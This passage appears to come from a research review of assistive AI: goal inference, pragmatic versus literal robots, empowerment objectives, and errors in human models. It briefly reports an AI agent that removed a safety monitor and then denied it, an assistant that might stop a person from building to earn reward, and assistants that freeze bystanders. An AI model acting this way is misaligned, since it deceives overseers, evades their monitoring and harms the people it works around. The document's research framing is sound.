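Two human models agree about users who want archiving. For users who want deletion, model 1 assigns probability 1/3 to dragging and 2/3 to the delete command, which matches the records. Model 2 reverses these probabilities, so the records are four times as probable under model 1. But an assistant with equal prior probabilities for the two goals needs the human model only to interpret a drag, because each of the other two actions reveals the goal. After a drag, model 1 leaves the probability of deletion at 1/2. Model 2 raises it to 2/3, which matches the share of the three recorded drags that came from users who wanted deletion.

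Model 2 does better partly by luck, because its error cancels the error in the equal prior. Six of the nine users wanted deletion, and with the right prior model 1 would also have reached 2/3. Still, a designer who tests a human model only on how well it predicts behaviour may be rewarding details that have no bearing on what the person wants.

### A robot that can't be redirected

Lazarski and Fisac draw the opposite conclusion about pragmatic assistants. They use the block-building game to argue that literal assistants can be impossible to correct.

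Two blocks are already stacked and two remain, one for the person and one for the robot. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. The person wants A, and the robot's prior probability for A is b. She puts her block at the side, as half the people who want B would also do, so the literal robot's belief in A becomes

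$$\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest the robot's belief in A can go, because the formula already treats her as perfectly rational. The robot builds A only if that belief exceeds one half, which it can't when b is below 1/3. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B, so neither move gets her shape A.

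A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because that move leaves no doubt. So it takes a block at the side to mean A. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot becomes certain of A and builds it, however small b was.

The table gives the average reward in this game when b = 0.25 and a quarter of people actually want A. Both kinds of person do equally well with the literal robot.

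| | She wants A | She wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, any person | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds here too, because the pragmatic robot with literal people has the lowest average. The pragmatic robot does better overall than the literal robot only if more than a third of people know the code. Yet only the pragmatic robot can give A to people who want it, and it does so for all of them, whether or not they are teaching.

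Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control even if its model of her is inaccurate. That is true for people who want A, but it hurts literal people who want B, because half of them put a block at the side and get the wrong shape. They could avoid this at no loss by always starting on top, but someone would have to tell them to do so.

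The downside is greatest when the robot has good reason to be confident. When b = 0.01, a literal robot averages 1.98, and a fully pragmatic robot working with literal people averages 1.01.

### What the signal requires

The proof that one move is enough to correct the robot has two main conditions: every goal must have its own signal, and the person must lose nothing by sending it. In the block game, people who want B can place their block in either position without loss, so they can leave the side position as a signal for A. With three goals and only two moves, at least two goals would have to share a signal. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions before it relies on the code that matches signals to goals, and reports failure if either doesn't hold, but it can't check whether the person uses that code.

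She also has to be almost perfectly rational. People who want B start on top because they expect the literal robot to slip sometimes, and it is less likely to slip when it is certain. With b = 0.25 and a robot whose own β is 1, starting on top is worth 1.76 to them and starting at the side 1.20. With b = 0.01 the values are 1.76 and 1.74, because the robot is already nearly sure of B wherever they start. The robot can then learn from where they start only if people notice a difference of 0.02. By Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, the pragmatic robot concludes from a block at the side that A is likelier than B only if it assumes people's β is above about 1.7 when b = 0.25, and above about 270 when b = 0.01.

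Nobody should expect that of a person stacking blocks. A robot that assumes a more realistic β would stay with B in the second case, as the literal robot does. Pragmatic reading therefore helps most when the robot is moderately wrong about what she wants. It helps much less when the robot is nearly certain and wrong, which is when she most needs to redirect it.

Lazarski and Fisac support their argument with calculations for this one game, whereas Milli and Dragan used recordings of people. The literal assistant looks like the safer default for users who have had no instruction. The case for a pragmatic robot is much better with a team that works together every day, because the team could agree on the code in advance.

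### Learning less when nothing fits

An obvious way for the person to protest in the block game would be to put her block on the far side of the table, where it fits neither shape. Lazarski and Fisac exclude such moves because they are very unlikely under both goals. They add that a robot would typically lose confidence after such a move and choose not to act.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues designed a robot that behaves somewhat like this. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup past someone, and she pushes the arm away because she wants the cup further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table. Her push happens to bring the cup a little closer to the table, so the robot learns to keep the cup low. Keeping a full probability distribution over θ doesn't prevent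 this mistake, because the distribution covers only the robot's existing hypotheses and leaves out the possibility that all of them are wrong.

The remedy is to ask how efficient the push was. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down, and a mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower a cup. Bobu and colleagues turn this into an estimate of β for each push:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^{*}\rVert^2\big)}$$

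Here $u_H$ is her push, $u_H^{*}$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. For that arm, if her squared effort was 10 and the gentlest push needed 9.5, the estimate is 7. If the gentlest push needed only 3, the estimate is 0.5. A low value suggests that she was correcting something the robot doesn't know about. The robot then scales its usual update by the probability that the push was relevant, so it learns nothing from a push it is sure was irrelevant.

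Twelve people tested the estimate by pushing the robot's arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues varied which of these features the robot's model included. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct, and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the included ones noticeably, so an ordinary robot would have learned something false from them. In a second study, people worked with a robot that learned during the task, and the method reduced this unintended learning.

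The drawback is that the robot sometimes ignores people. The woman with the cup wanted more room, and a robot that learns nothing from her push will come just as close next time. Milli and colleagues' assistant can do better when its model fails, because an order specifies an action it can carry out without understanding the reason, whereas a push reveals much less about what to do afterwards.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up, extended the idea to demonstrations, where a person guides the robot through the whole task. It also acknowledges that the method is limited because a robot with a very rich set of hypotheses may always find one that fits. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to add features generously, since extra features make an assistant more obedient but less able to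 notice that it has misunderstood. One option the paper suggests is to start with a simple model and, when confidence is low under every hypothesis, switch to a richer one that needs more data and computation.

### Instructions as the main evidence

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026, its public description of how its models should behave, takes a similar position for commercial models. It makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A model should look beyond the literal words but needs a reason to depart from them.

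Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, for example, it may point out that she could regret sending it and help her think it over. But it shouldn't act as though she has already changed her mind just because it predicts she will.

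In Milli and colleagues' terms, this deliberately gives up some of the autonomy advantage. Their best assistant eventually ignores every order that isn't the best one. Under the Spec, a user may insist on a poor choice after a warning, even if the assistant has correctly predicted that she will regret it. Milli and colleagues favour obedience for now because models of people are unreliable. OpenAI's reason is that the decision belongs to the user, which would be true even if the model of her were perfect.

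The difference will matter more as assistants remember more about their users. In the simulations, the assistant was most obedient at the first order and became less so as it learned. The new Spec also covers how models should use past conversations and memories, and according to Mowshowitz, this context shouldn't override the details of a request. For example, an assistant that knows a user always archives her invoices should still delete one if she tells it to.

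The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always do so. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

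## The view that assistants should help without inferring goals

An assistant can often help someone without knowing what she wants. If a box blocks a corridor, moving it helps her whichever room she is going to. If she is writing a program, the assistant can type the routine lines that almost any version of it would need. Some researchers would build assistants to help in this way, increasing what the person can do and leaving the choice of goal to her.

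*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) argues that goals are hard to infer because people often act in ways that don't serve their goals, may not know what those goals are, and may change them. An assistant that optimises a slightly wrong inferred reward function can do harm, as the file example showed when one number in the human model was wrong. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent who prepares a child to make her own decisions instead of choosing the best life for her.

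*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes a milder version of the problem that programmers face every day. A coding assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then spends her time fixing the one part that rested on a wrong assumption. Clarifying questions would prevent some of this, but they interrupt her.

Privacy is another argument for this view, since an assistant that keeps no model of its users' intentions leaves less to misuse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who train language models to infer people's goals in *MindZero*, warn that such models could be misused for manipulation or surveillance.

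### Measuring what someone can do

The usual measure is empowerment, a person's influence over future states of the world. It is high when she has several actions that each lead reliably to a different result, and zero when all her actions lead to the same result.

The formula uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing improves a prediction of another. Here it is how much knowing the person's action $a^H$ improves a prediction of a later state $s^+$, starting from the current state s:

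$$I(a^H;\,s^+\mid s)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the answer is in bits. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing her next n actions could produce. That maximum is hard to compute, so Myers and colleagues instead use the mutual information produced by her actual behavior, which they call effective empowerment.

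Suppose the user in the earlier example is equally likely to restore the file from the bin or empty the bin next. If the assistant leaves the bin alone, the file survives with probability 0.5 overall and with probability 1 if she restores it, and the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.5 is 1. The figure is the same if she empties the bin, so her action carries 1 bit of information about whether the file survives. If the assistant empties the bin first, the file is gone whatever she does, and her action carries 0 bits.

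An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore leaves the bin alone. It doesn't need a belief about whether she wanted deletion or archiving, or a value for losing the file. This is safe here but not much help, because leaving the bin alone was worth 0 in the original example and asking was worth 2.5.

If she empties the bin nine times out of ten, her effective empowerment falls to 0.47 bits because her action is easier to predict. Her empowerment by Klyubin's definition is still 1 bit, because she could choose either action.

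An assistant should also prepare for choices that come later, so Myers and colleagues add up the mutual information over time:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The later state $s^+$ is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely. An assistant maximising this total might clear a corridor now because the person will have more choices at the far end.

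### Does more influence mean more of what she wants?

Influence is useful to people only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection between the two. If γ is close enough to 1, so that the assistant looks far ahead, then

$$J\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathcal E}$$

where J is the reward that people receive on average and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees them at least some reward.

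The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with coefficient β, that they could eventually reach any state, and that their reward functions are spread evenly over the possible states, so that someone is as likely to value one arrangement of the world as any other. Real preferences aren't spread evenly. Most arrangements of a kitchen, for example, are of no use to anybody. The proof also gives only a lower limit on reward, and for a given level of empowerment that limit halves if β doubles. It doesn't show that the most empowering assistant gives people the most reward.

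The method, ESR, estimates empowerment with neural networks. The networks are trained to pick the state that actually followed out of a batch of others. This teaches them to score how likely a later state is, with and without the person's current action as an input. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula for mutual information. The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with that difference as its reward.

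Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks. With two blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from how widely random movements spread out. On harder grids, with up to ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

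| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR won in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant was a weak baseline, since it did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The comparison therefore doesn't show how ESR would do against an assistant that infers rewards well. ESR also has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, and no real people took part.

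### Typing only the obvious part

Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to coding assistants. When a programmer writes routine code, her next line is easy to predict, so typing it herself gives her little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should type the routine code and stop when she has a real decision to make.

Their method, Empower, trains a model on programs that already exist. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the following text is. The assistant then learns to write the longest stretch that satisfies

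$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, a token is a short piece of text and η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the probability of the whole stretch has to stay above about 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.45, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

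The language model Gemma-3-27B simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code. On average, it solved almost three times as many problems with Empower as with an assistant fine-tuned on the same programs without the stopping rule. Gemma had also written the training programs, which may have made its next lines unusually easy to predict, but Empower still did better when a different model simulated the programmer.

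Eighteen people then tried Empower and an ordinary model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empower | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

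People liked an assistant that interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. They also accepted fewer of Empower's suggestions in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. The threshold in this study was much looser, at η = 4, which lets a stretch continue until its probability falls to about 0.06. Empower's suggestions were also half as long, so some of the preference may have been for shorter suggestions. The study didn't include an assistant that infers the programmer's goal.

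Empower doesn't entirely avoid guessing at goals, either. A language model's prediction of the next line is in effect an average over all the programs somebody might be writing. A confident prediction means that nearly all of those programs continue in the same way. The assistant acts only in those cases, so it relies on what the possible goals have in common without ever listing them.

Predictability is also a rough guide to influence. Ellis and colleagues show that a programmer's influence can't exceed the unpredictability of what she writes, so a predictable line can't matter much by this measure. But an unpredictable line may not matter either, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and the program works the same whatever she calls it.

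### Options people don't want

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new baby has fewer choices of holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. A user who throws away a scan of her passport may want it gone for good, but an assistant that preserves her options would keep it. Such an assistant would also be a poor choice for someone trying to block gambling sites on her own computer.

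A defender could reply that the assistant should follow the person's instructions and use empowerment only to decide what they do not cover. That works when the person says what she wants, but the difficulty from the start has been that people leave things out.

Counting bits also ignores how much each choice matters to her. A choice between two fonts is worth 1 bit if she is equally likely to pick either, the same as the choice between keeping the file and losing it. An assistant that counts bits and can protect only one of these choices has no reason to protect the one about the file. An assistant that infers goals also has trouble comparing values, as the coffee and tea example showed, but it can at least represent that losing the file is worse than getting the wrong font.

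### Everyone else in the room

An assistant that gives one person more control can take it away from someone else. If it reserves all the good meeting rooms for a manager, her colleagues will struggle to arrange their own meetings. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it as

$$D_B=J_B(\pi^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi^R)$$

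where $J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment over time, $\pi^R$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in this case an assistant that acts at random. A positive number means that the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant.

Researchers generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. For each grid, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often each type of assistant disempowered the bystander.

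| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Chance could explain the differences in the top two rows, but not those in the bottom two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing her removes. The empowering assistant estimates the user's influence by modelling a bystander who moves at random, so its estimate already accounts for her movements and it gains less by freezing her.

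This objection applies to both kinds of assistant, and more strongly to the one that infers goals once it can do a lot. Neither gives any weight to the bystander. In some grids the harm was an omission. The bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking her in. She was no worse off than she would have been with no assistant, and this counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random sometimes moves the box by accident.

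Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. They tested this in 106 layouts where the original empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. This method also requires someone to choose the weights, and the assistant needs information about what every bystander can do.

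### It still has to predict people

To calculate someone's influence, an assistant has to predict what she might do and what would happen as a result. Myers and colleagues learn these predictions from her behaviour, so they don't have to assume how her goals shape what she does. Ellis and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in for the programmer, but predictions from either method can be wrong.

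How much a wrong model of the user matters depends on the method. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the user will empty the bin with probability 0.98. An assistant that infers her goal with similar false confidence deletes the file, as in the original example. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment has a reason to wait unless it is completely certain what she will do. Here it leaves the bin alone, because the 2% chance that she will restore the file makes her choice worth 0.14 bits, and deleting the file would make it worth nothing.

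Empower, the practical method that people have used, would bring back the overconfident mistake that the theory avoids. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could work out when a person would predictably take some action and take it for her. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that gave a probability of 0.98 to her emptying the bin would empty it.

### How hard is it to learn what someone wants?

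The other argument for empowerment is that inferring goals takes too much computation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the clearest theoretical answer, for the repeated game they study.

Their comparison with the best fixed pair of policies, which they call assistance regret, counts only a fraction α of what that pair would have earned:

$$\text{Regret}_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\,\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H,\pi^R;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

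Here T is the number of rounds and $r_t$ is the reward the pair received in round t. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 and the actual pair earned 600, the regret is 400 when α is 1 and 32 when α is 1 − 1/e (about 0.632).

The difficulty is again the number of possible policies. With four actions and ten values of θ, the person has more than a million possible rules, and pairing each with every way the assistant could reply gives about 268 million combinations.

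Finding the best pair is hard even when her actions do nothing but send a signal and she has only k signals. Each of the assistant's actions would satisfy some of her possible wishes. The assistant can respond to k signals with at most k different actions, so the best pair uses the k actions that together satisfy the most wishes. Choosing those actions is the maximum coverage problem. Computer scientists have known since 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best answer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

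A simple procedure reaches that fraction. To choose k actions, it starts with the one that satisfies the most wishes, then repeatedly adds the one that satisfies the most further wishes. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games have the same pattern of diminishing returns, and they use it to design efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 63% of the best pair's. Under the standard assumption that RP and NP are different classes of problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, whether or not it infers goals.

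The person and the assistant also have to learn separately without confusing each other. In the algorithms, the person rarely changes what her actions mean, and the assistant keeps a separate record of what works after each action so that it can adapt when a meaning changes. Total regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new policy, total regret grows roughly as √T. Playing 16 times as many rounds would cut the average regret per round to about half without the code and about a quarter with it.

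The 63% guarantee holds even in the worst possible game, and ordinary games may be much easier. But it requires the person to run her half of the algorithm, which nobody does while tidying files. It also fails if her preferences can respond to what has happened so far. With ten possible preferences and nine signals, an opponent who picks the least convenient preference each round can hold the pair to half the maximum reward on average. The best fixed pair would have earned at least 90% of the maximum, so meeting the guarantee would take at least about 57%.

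### A house out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰

The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* shows what inference can do in a large problem when there is no such guarantee.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at the building task. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

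The solution separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. The neural network that predicts the house and the person's next action also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. To plan, the assistant simulates one of its own actions, samples a likely response from the person, and averages the reward over the houses it predicts are possible. This is similar to how the program AlphaZero searches ahead in chess.

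The assistant can handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses because its network predicts which type of block belongs in each place instead of listing every house. A house fits in a space of 9 by 8 by 8 blocks, so there are at most 576 places to predict. Most of the computation happens in training, and once trained, the assistant did just as well without searching ahead.

The choice of human model mattered a great deal. The researchers compared eight models, some of them trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. After three minutes, people building alone had finished 25% of the house. A simulated player close to Boltzmann-rational had finished 79%, one that only imitated the recordings 9%, and one that combined imitation with planning 26%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising players did worst when paired with other simulated players, so the researchers used the combined model.

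They then compared three ways to train an assistant.

| Assistant | Simulated player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Acts only when sure what the player will do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Infers the goal and plans | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant in the second row was meant to resemble coding tools that complete a programmer's text. It wasn't trained to maximise empowerment, but it follows much the same rule as Empower, and it saved the player five actions out of 245. In a house, the possible plans share few steps, so an assistant that does only the obvious has little to do. The possible plans share far more steps in routine code.

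Sixteen people built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the goal-inferring assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the one that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

### Learning to infer goals without labels

A game designer can generate any number of houses with known plans, but recordings of ordinary life rarely include what the person was thinking. Zhang and colleagues designed their training method for recordings that lack this information.

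A language model watches someone's behaviour and writes down several guesses about her goal, each with a probability. A separate planner or language model then estimates how likely her actions would have been under each guess. The reward for a set of guesses is

$$\sum_i q_i\,\log\big[P(\text{actions}\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big]\;-\;\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

where $m_i$ is a guess, $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it and $P(m_i)$ is how plausible it was to begin with. The last part, called entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probability over several guesses.

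This reward is highest when the probabilities match Bayes' rule. In the file example, the two products inside the brackets are 0.45 for deletion and 0.15 for archiving, so the best probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, as before. Without the entropy term, the model would do best by giving deletion a probability of 1.

In simulated household tasks, such as setting a table, a small model trained this way helped a simulated person finish 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. Without extended reasoning, Google's Gemini-3-Flash helped her finish 17.7% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped her finish 9.4% faster. In a simpler grid world, the trained models sped up the task by 23 to 25%, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 gave no speedup because their guesses about the goal kept changing and the helper kept changing direction.

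The saving fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model could make only one guess, and to 5.2% without the entropy reward. An assistant that settles on a goal too early wastes time helping with the wrong one. When Zhang and colleagues stopped checking whether goals were plausible to begin with, the saving fell only to 17.0%. Without that check, though, a model can score well by guessing that the person wants every object in the house.

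Twelve people also tried the assistant. It saved them 19.7% of their time on average, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the assistant and Gemini could be due to chance.

These results weaken the claim that inference takes too much computation, although methods that run the Bayesian calculation with a language model at every step were too slow to include in the assistance tests. With training, most of that computation happens before anyone uses the assistant. The small model used less than a fifth of the computation of a much larger open model, which saved only 12.3%.

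The training needs no labels, but it still needs a human model to estimate how likely each action would be under each goal. If that model gave a probability of 0.02 that a user who wants a file archived would drag it to the bin, the reward would train the assistant to be 98% sure that a user who does this wants the file deleted.

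## How far a wrong model of behaviour leads inference astray

In the file example, the assistant did no damage when it assumed 0.03 instead of the true 0.3, but it emptied the bin when it assumed 0.02. Nobody will ever write a human model with exactly the right numbers, so an assistant that relies on inference is safe only if small errors in the model usually cause small errors in what it infers. Researchers have proved that a small error in the model can cause a large one in the inference, and have also found conditions under which the inference error stays small.

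The usual remedy for a bad estimate is more data, but here even unlimited data may not be enough.

### The same behaviour, opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an assistant could work out what a person wants if it already knew exactly what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill and biases. The assistant sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

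With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The most troubling case is the person's mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

Someone who wants R and pursues it well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible. In the file example, a user drags the file to the bin with probability 0.90 if β = 1 and she finds doing so better by 2.2, or if β = −1 and she finds it worse by 2.2. Observing more drags cannot distinguish the two cases. An assistant that settled on the second description when the first was true would work to bring about what she was trying to avoid.

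When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so the true pair and its mirror image are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One describes a person who wants nothing and happens to act as she does, and another describes a person who wants, at every moment, exactly what she is doing. A believable pair needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number will shift what she is willing to pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

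Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about mirror images and absurd pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argued but did not prove that believable accounts are more complex.

Watching a person in enough different environments can resolve some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but it can't separate her reward function from her planner, because the assistant already knows what she would do in every environment. If the assistant assumes nothing about her planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

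People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. Requiring β to be positive in the Boltzmann model is one such assumption, because it rules out the mirror image. Inference can work once somebody supplies an assumption like this, but behavioural data can't show whether the assumption is right.

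### Errors in ordinary data

Steinhardt and Evans describe how models of people go wrong in practice. An observer may misjudge what someone was able to do, and conclude that she disliked an option she never had. The record of what she did may also need interpreting. If a pilot is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether that reveals anything about his values. If a program labels the actions in a video of the attack, its label for the reflex would determine whether the inference treats it as evidence of his values.

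Wrong assumptions about what a person knew or remembered also distort inferences about what she wants. If she keeps forgetting her passwords, an assistant that assumes she remembers them could infer that she enjoys resetting them.

Long-term plans are harder still to infer. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but some wrong details might predict only 98 correctly. A designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would pick the one that is completely wrong about what she wants.

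The available data makes this worse. Online services mostly hold short records of many people, and their longer records leave out what happens offline. A longer record may show that a student read course notes every evening, but not that she was studying for an exam.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

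One experiment measured the damage from a wrong model by simulating people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. A robot inferred each person's reward function from her route, but it was wrong about which routes she could have shown it. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| The robot's mistake | Average regret |
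|---|---|
| Adds options she didn't have, all worse than her choice | −0.04 |
| Leaves out options she rejected | 0.04 |
| Does both, and her choice is still the best of all | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have, one better than her choice | 0.23 |
| Adds a better option and leaves out some she rejected | 2.06 |

In the first row, the robot's mistake helps. Suppose the shopper sees only two of the shop's ten packs and buys the one she would have chosen from all ten. A robot that thinks she compared all ten concludes, correctly, that she prefers that pack to the other nine, even though she never made that comparison. The average benefit was tiny compared with the variation between runs, and the second row is the exact reverse. Freedman and colleagues proved that average regret is zero if each mistake is as likely as its reverse and she would make the same choice either way.

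The last row is the harmful case. Suppose, for example, that a commuter has no car and the trains aren't running. She can take a 60-minute bus or a 90-minute one, and she takes the faster bus. Her assistant's model of her options leaves out the slower bus and wrongly includes a 20-minute train and a 30-minute drive, so in that model she chose the slowest option.

Suppose the assistant starts out 99% sure that she dislikes long journeys, and uses the Boltzmann model with a value of 1 for every ten minutes. It gives her a 0.013 probability of choosing the bus if she dislikes long journeys and 0.94 if she likes them. After she takes the bus one morning, its confidence that she dislikes them falls to 58%, and after a second morning it falls to 2%. With the right list of options, the first morning would have made it more confident that she dislikes them.

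In the grids, this kind of mistake led the robot to infer that the person wanted to take long routes and cross lava, when she was trying to avoid both. The largest regret was 24.7, but the median was zero for every kind of mistake.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had many options, because the robot is then less likely to leave out the ones they rejected. This makes the worst mistake less likely, but the peanut example would still go wrong, because the robot's error there was to add an option. In a test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and that one addition gave it a badly wrong belief.

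### Assuming the wrong bias

An assistant can know what options a person had and still misread why she chose as she did. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious, with a utility of −1, and the assistant has to infer how much she values finishing. Alice waits until the last possible day.

A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because waiting only delays the benefit. So when Alice still hasn't written it after six days, an assistant that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes is very confident that the paper is worth less than 1 to her. When she finally writes it, the assistant attributes the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. Another assistant allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present, which is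 a common explanation of procrastination. It never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many more biases by simulating people who, for example, overestimate their control over events, feel losses more strongly than gains, or plan only a few steps ahead. They had to use simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inferred one.

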